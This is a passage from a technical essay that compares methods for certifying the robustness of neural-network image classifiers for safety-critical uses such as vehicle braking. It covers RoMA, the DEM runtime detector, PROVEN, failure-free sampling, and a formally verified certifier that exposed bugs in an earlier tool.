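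When scores fail RoMA's normality test, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the set of disturbances until the scores look normal and flagging the excluded disturbances as uncertified. But the authority was supposed to fix that set beforehand. If the developer can shrink it after seeing the data, the certificate covers only disturbances whose scores look normal, and the excluded ones may be the most dangerous.

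They also recommend retraining a network that fails and testing it again. Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee unless the test accounts for them. If each unsafe version has a 1 percent chance of passing by luck, 50 independent attempts give a 39 percent chance that at least one passes. An authority could prevent this by requiring developers to register every attempt and dividing the permitted risk among the attempts.

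Levy and Perl admit that industry has not adopted RoMA or gRoMA, that an authority may choose the wrong disturbances, and that the certificate does not cover inputs outside the agreed domain. They suggest using an onboard monitor to detect such inputs and bring the vehicle to a safe state. They also say that RoMA offers no guarantee against deliberate attacks, so the certificate could meet at most part of the AI Act's requirements on robustness and security.

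### Checking each answer as it arrives

DEM, the tool by Katz and colleagues, certifies individual outputs while the network is running. It adds 1,000 random disturbances to each input and counts how many leave the prediction unchanged. If the count exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the answer; otherwise, it passes the input to a person. The idea is that a normal image usually lies well inside its class, while an image altered by an attacker tends to lie in a small region where the network makes errors.

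Katz and colleagues choose the radius and threshold separately for each class. They took CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly, attacked them with PGD, and searched for the settings that best separated the two groups. They then tested the settings on other images. The results for ResNet include these:

| Class | Genuine images accepted | Attacked images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 99% |
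| Ship | 88% | 96% |
| Airplane | 63% | 92% |
| Horse | 65% | 88% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% |

DEM is a considerable improvement on an earlier detector, LID, which caught only 43 to 57 percent of the attacked images for this network. A second version of DEM can also answer "unknown", so that people need to review only the doubtful cases.

Katz and colleagues state that the first version's results as a whole do not meet aerospace standards, but suggest that some categories do. The results can't support that suggestion, because even the best ResNet category had only 452 attacked images. If DEM had caught every one, this would show with 99 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1 percent of attacked images in that category.

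Katz and colleagues also removed ordinary mistakes before calibration. These were the test images, about 12 percent, that the ResNet model misclassifies without any attack. A high count therefore shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. They also didn't test DEM against an attacker who knows about it and looks for a point deep inside the wrong class, where most noisy copies would agree on the wrong answer. DEM's counts resemble those in randomized smoothing but don't provide a certified radius.

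Each check takes less than 0.003 seconds, fast enough for a camera that records 30 frames a second. But if the monitor rejected half the frames, as it does for genuine cats, a human reviewer would have to inspect 15 pictures a second, which is too fast for a person. In a car, the fallback would have to be automatic, such as slowing down, and the safety calculation would have to include the fallback's own risks.

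### Where the charge of inadequacy holds

In 2021, Levy and Katz objected to margin bounds because they focus on the worst case. In 2024, Katz and colleagues objected again, for a different reason. They listed PROVEN and the sampling method of Anderson and Sojoudi among approaches with "significant margins of error", which they consider unsuitable for aerospace. The table compares these two approaches with RoMA on the points that matter for certification.

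| Criterion | PROVEN | Failure-free sampling | RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise it can handle | independent and bounded, or Gaussian with a correction for the tails | any noise that someone can simulate | the same, if the scores look normal |
| Likely direction of error | rejects good networks | rejects good networks, with a known risk δ of accepting a bad one | either direction |
| Reaching η = 10⁻⁹ | cheap if the linear bounds are tight | 11.5 billion runs per input at δ = 10⁻⁵ | extrapolates from about 1,000 runs |
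| Large, deep networks | radius close to the worst-case radius | no loss | no loss |
| Needs the weights | yes | no | no |
| Attacks | none beyond the worst-case radius | none | none |

The assumed noise is a weakness of all three methods, so it gives no reason to prefer RoMA, but it can be a reason to combine them. In the braking example, thermal noise occurs in every frame, so it needs the smallest η. It is also roughly independent from pixel to pixel, which suits an analytic bound. Scratches change many pixels together, so they need sampling. A scratch stays on the lens, so an hour's drive involves one draw instead of 108,000. If one hour in 100,000 involves a scratched lens, a budget of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows a failure in one such hour out of 10,000. About 46,000 failure-free simulations of an hour's drive with a scratched lens would show this with 99 percent confidence.

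The complaint about margins of error conflates two kinds of error. PROVEN's bounds can be far too low, a serious practical defect because hardly any large network would pass at a useful radius. But a valid lower bound can't make an unsafe network look safe, and safety engineers often accept pessimistic assumptions, as when they must treat ordinary icing as certain. RoMA's estimates can err in either direction, so they can make an unsafe network look safe. gRoMA's error term of five percentage points is enormous by aviation standards.

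The strongest objection to PROVEN and the splitting methods is that they scale poorly. This objection doesn't apply to Anderson and Sojoudi's method, whose sample size is the same for every network. Needing access to the weights is less of a problem than Levy and Perl suggest when they call it "an insurmountable barrier" for proprietary models. An outside laboratory may have no access, but a manufacturer applying for approval has its own weights and could run the analysis itself. Aviation software developers already show regulators far more than a program's inputs and outputs.

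A certifier could also reasonably ask for proof instead of a probability. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹, so engineers must rely on other reasoning, such as formal verification. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if designers build the system to suit it. For a network, this could mean keeping it small or training it to have a low Lipschitz constant. A worst-case proof needs no noise distribution and no η, but it covers only a stated property around stated inputs, and it can't establish that the network recognises pedestrians.

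Certifying a network against deliberate attacks requires worst-case evidence in any case. A manufacturer can count how often lenses get scratched and use the frequency as an exposure weight, but an attacker chooses both the moment and the disturbance, so neither a past frequency nor a small η offers much protection. PROVEN's linear functions also give a worst-case radius with almost no extra computation, an advantage its critics overlook. Where that radius is too small, the alternatives are a network with a proven Lipschitz bound or a smoothed classifier.

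A certificate can also be false because of a flaw in the program that issued it. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in a certifier published by Leino and colleagues in 2021, which certifies predictions using bounds on the margins' Lipschitz constants.

The first flaw came from a tiny number that the code added to avoid dividing by zero. In layers with small weights, this made the computed Lipschitz constant far too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42 percent of test images were both correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682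 of the 10,000 images. A developer could use the same rescaling to pass off a fragile network as robust.

The second flaw made the program certify inputs at every radius when all classes had equal scores, even though every margin is then zero and the slightest disturbance may change the prediction. The third was a rounding error that turned very small Lipschitz constants into zero, with the same result. Apart from these bugs, the method for estimating the constants approaches the true value from below, so it does not guarantee an upper bound.

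Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. The replacement computes with exact fractions and approaches the constants from above. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, it certified 95.74 percent of test images at a radius of 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the flawed program. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for that classifier and 19 hours for a network that classifies small colour photographs with only 57.7 percent accuracy.

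The new certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step. A sampling test can run the finished network on the hardware it will be deployed on, so it includes the effects of rounding. The core of the test is a short loop that counts failures, which is far easier to check than code that computes linear bounds, though a faulty noise generator could still invalidate every certificate.
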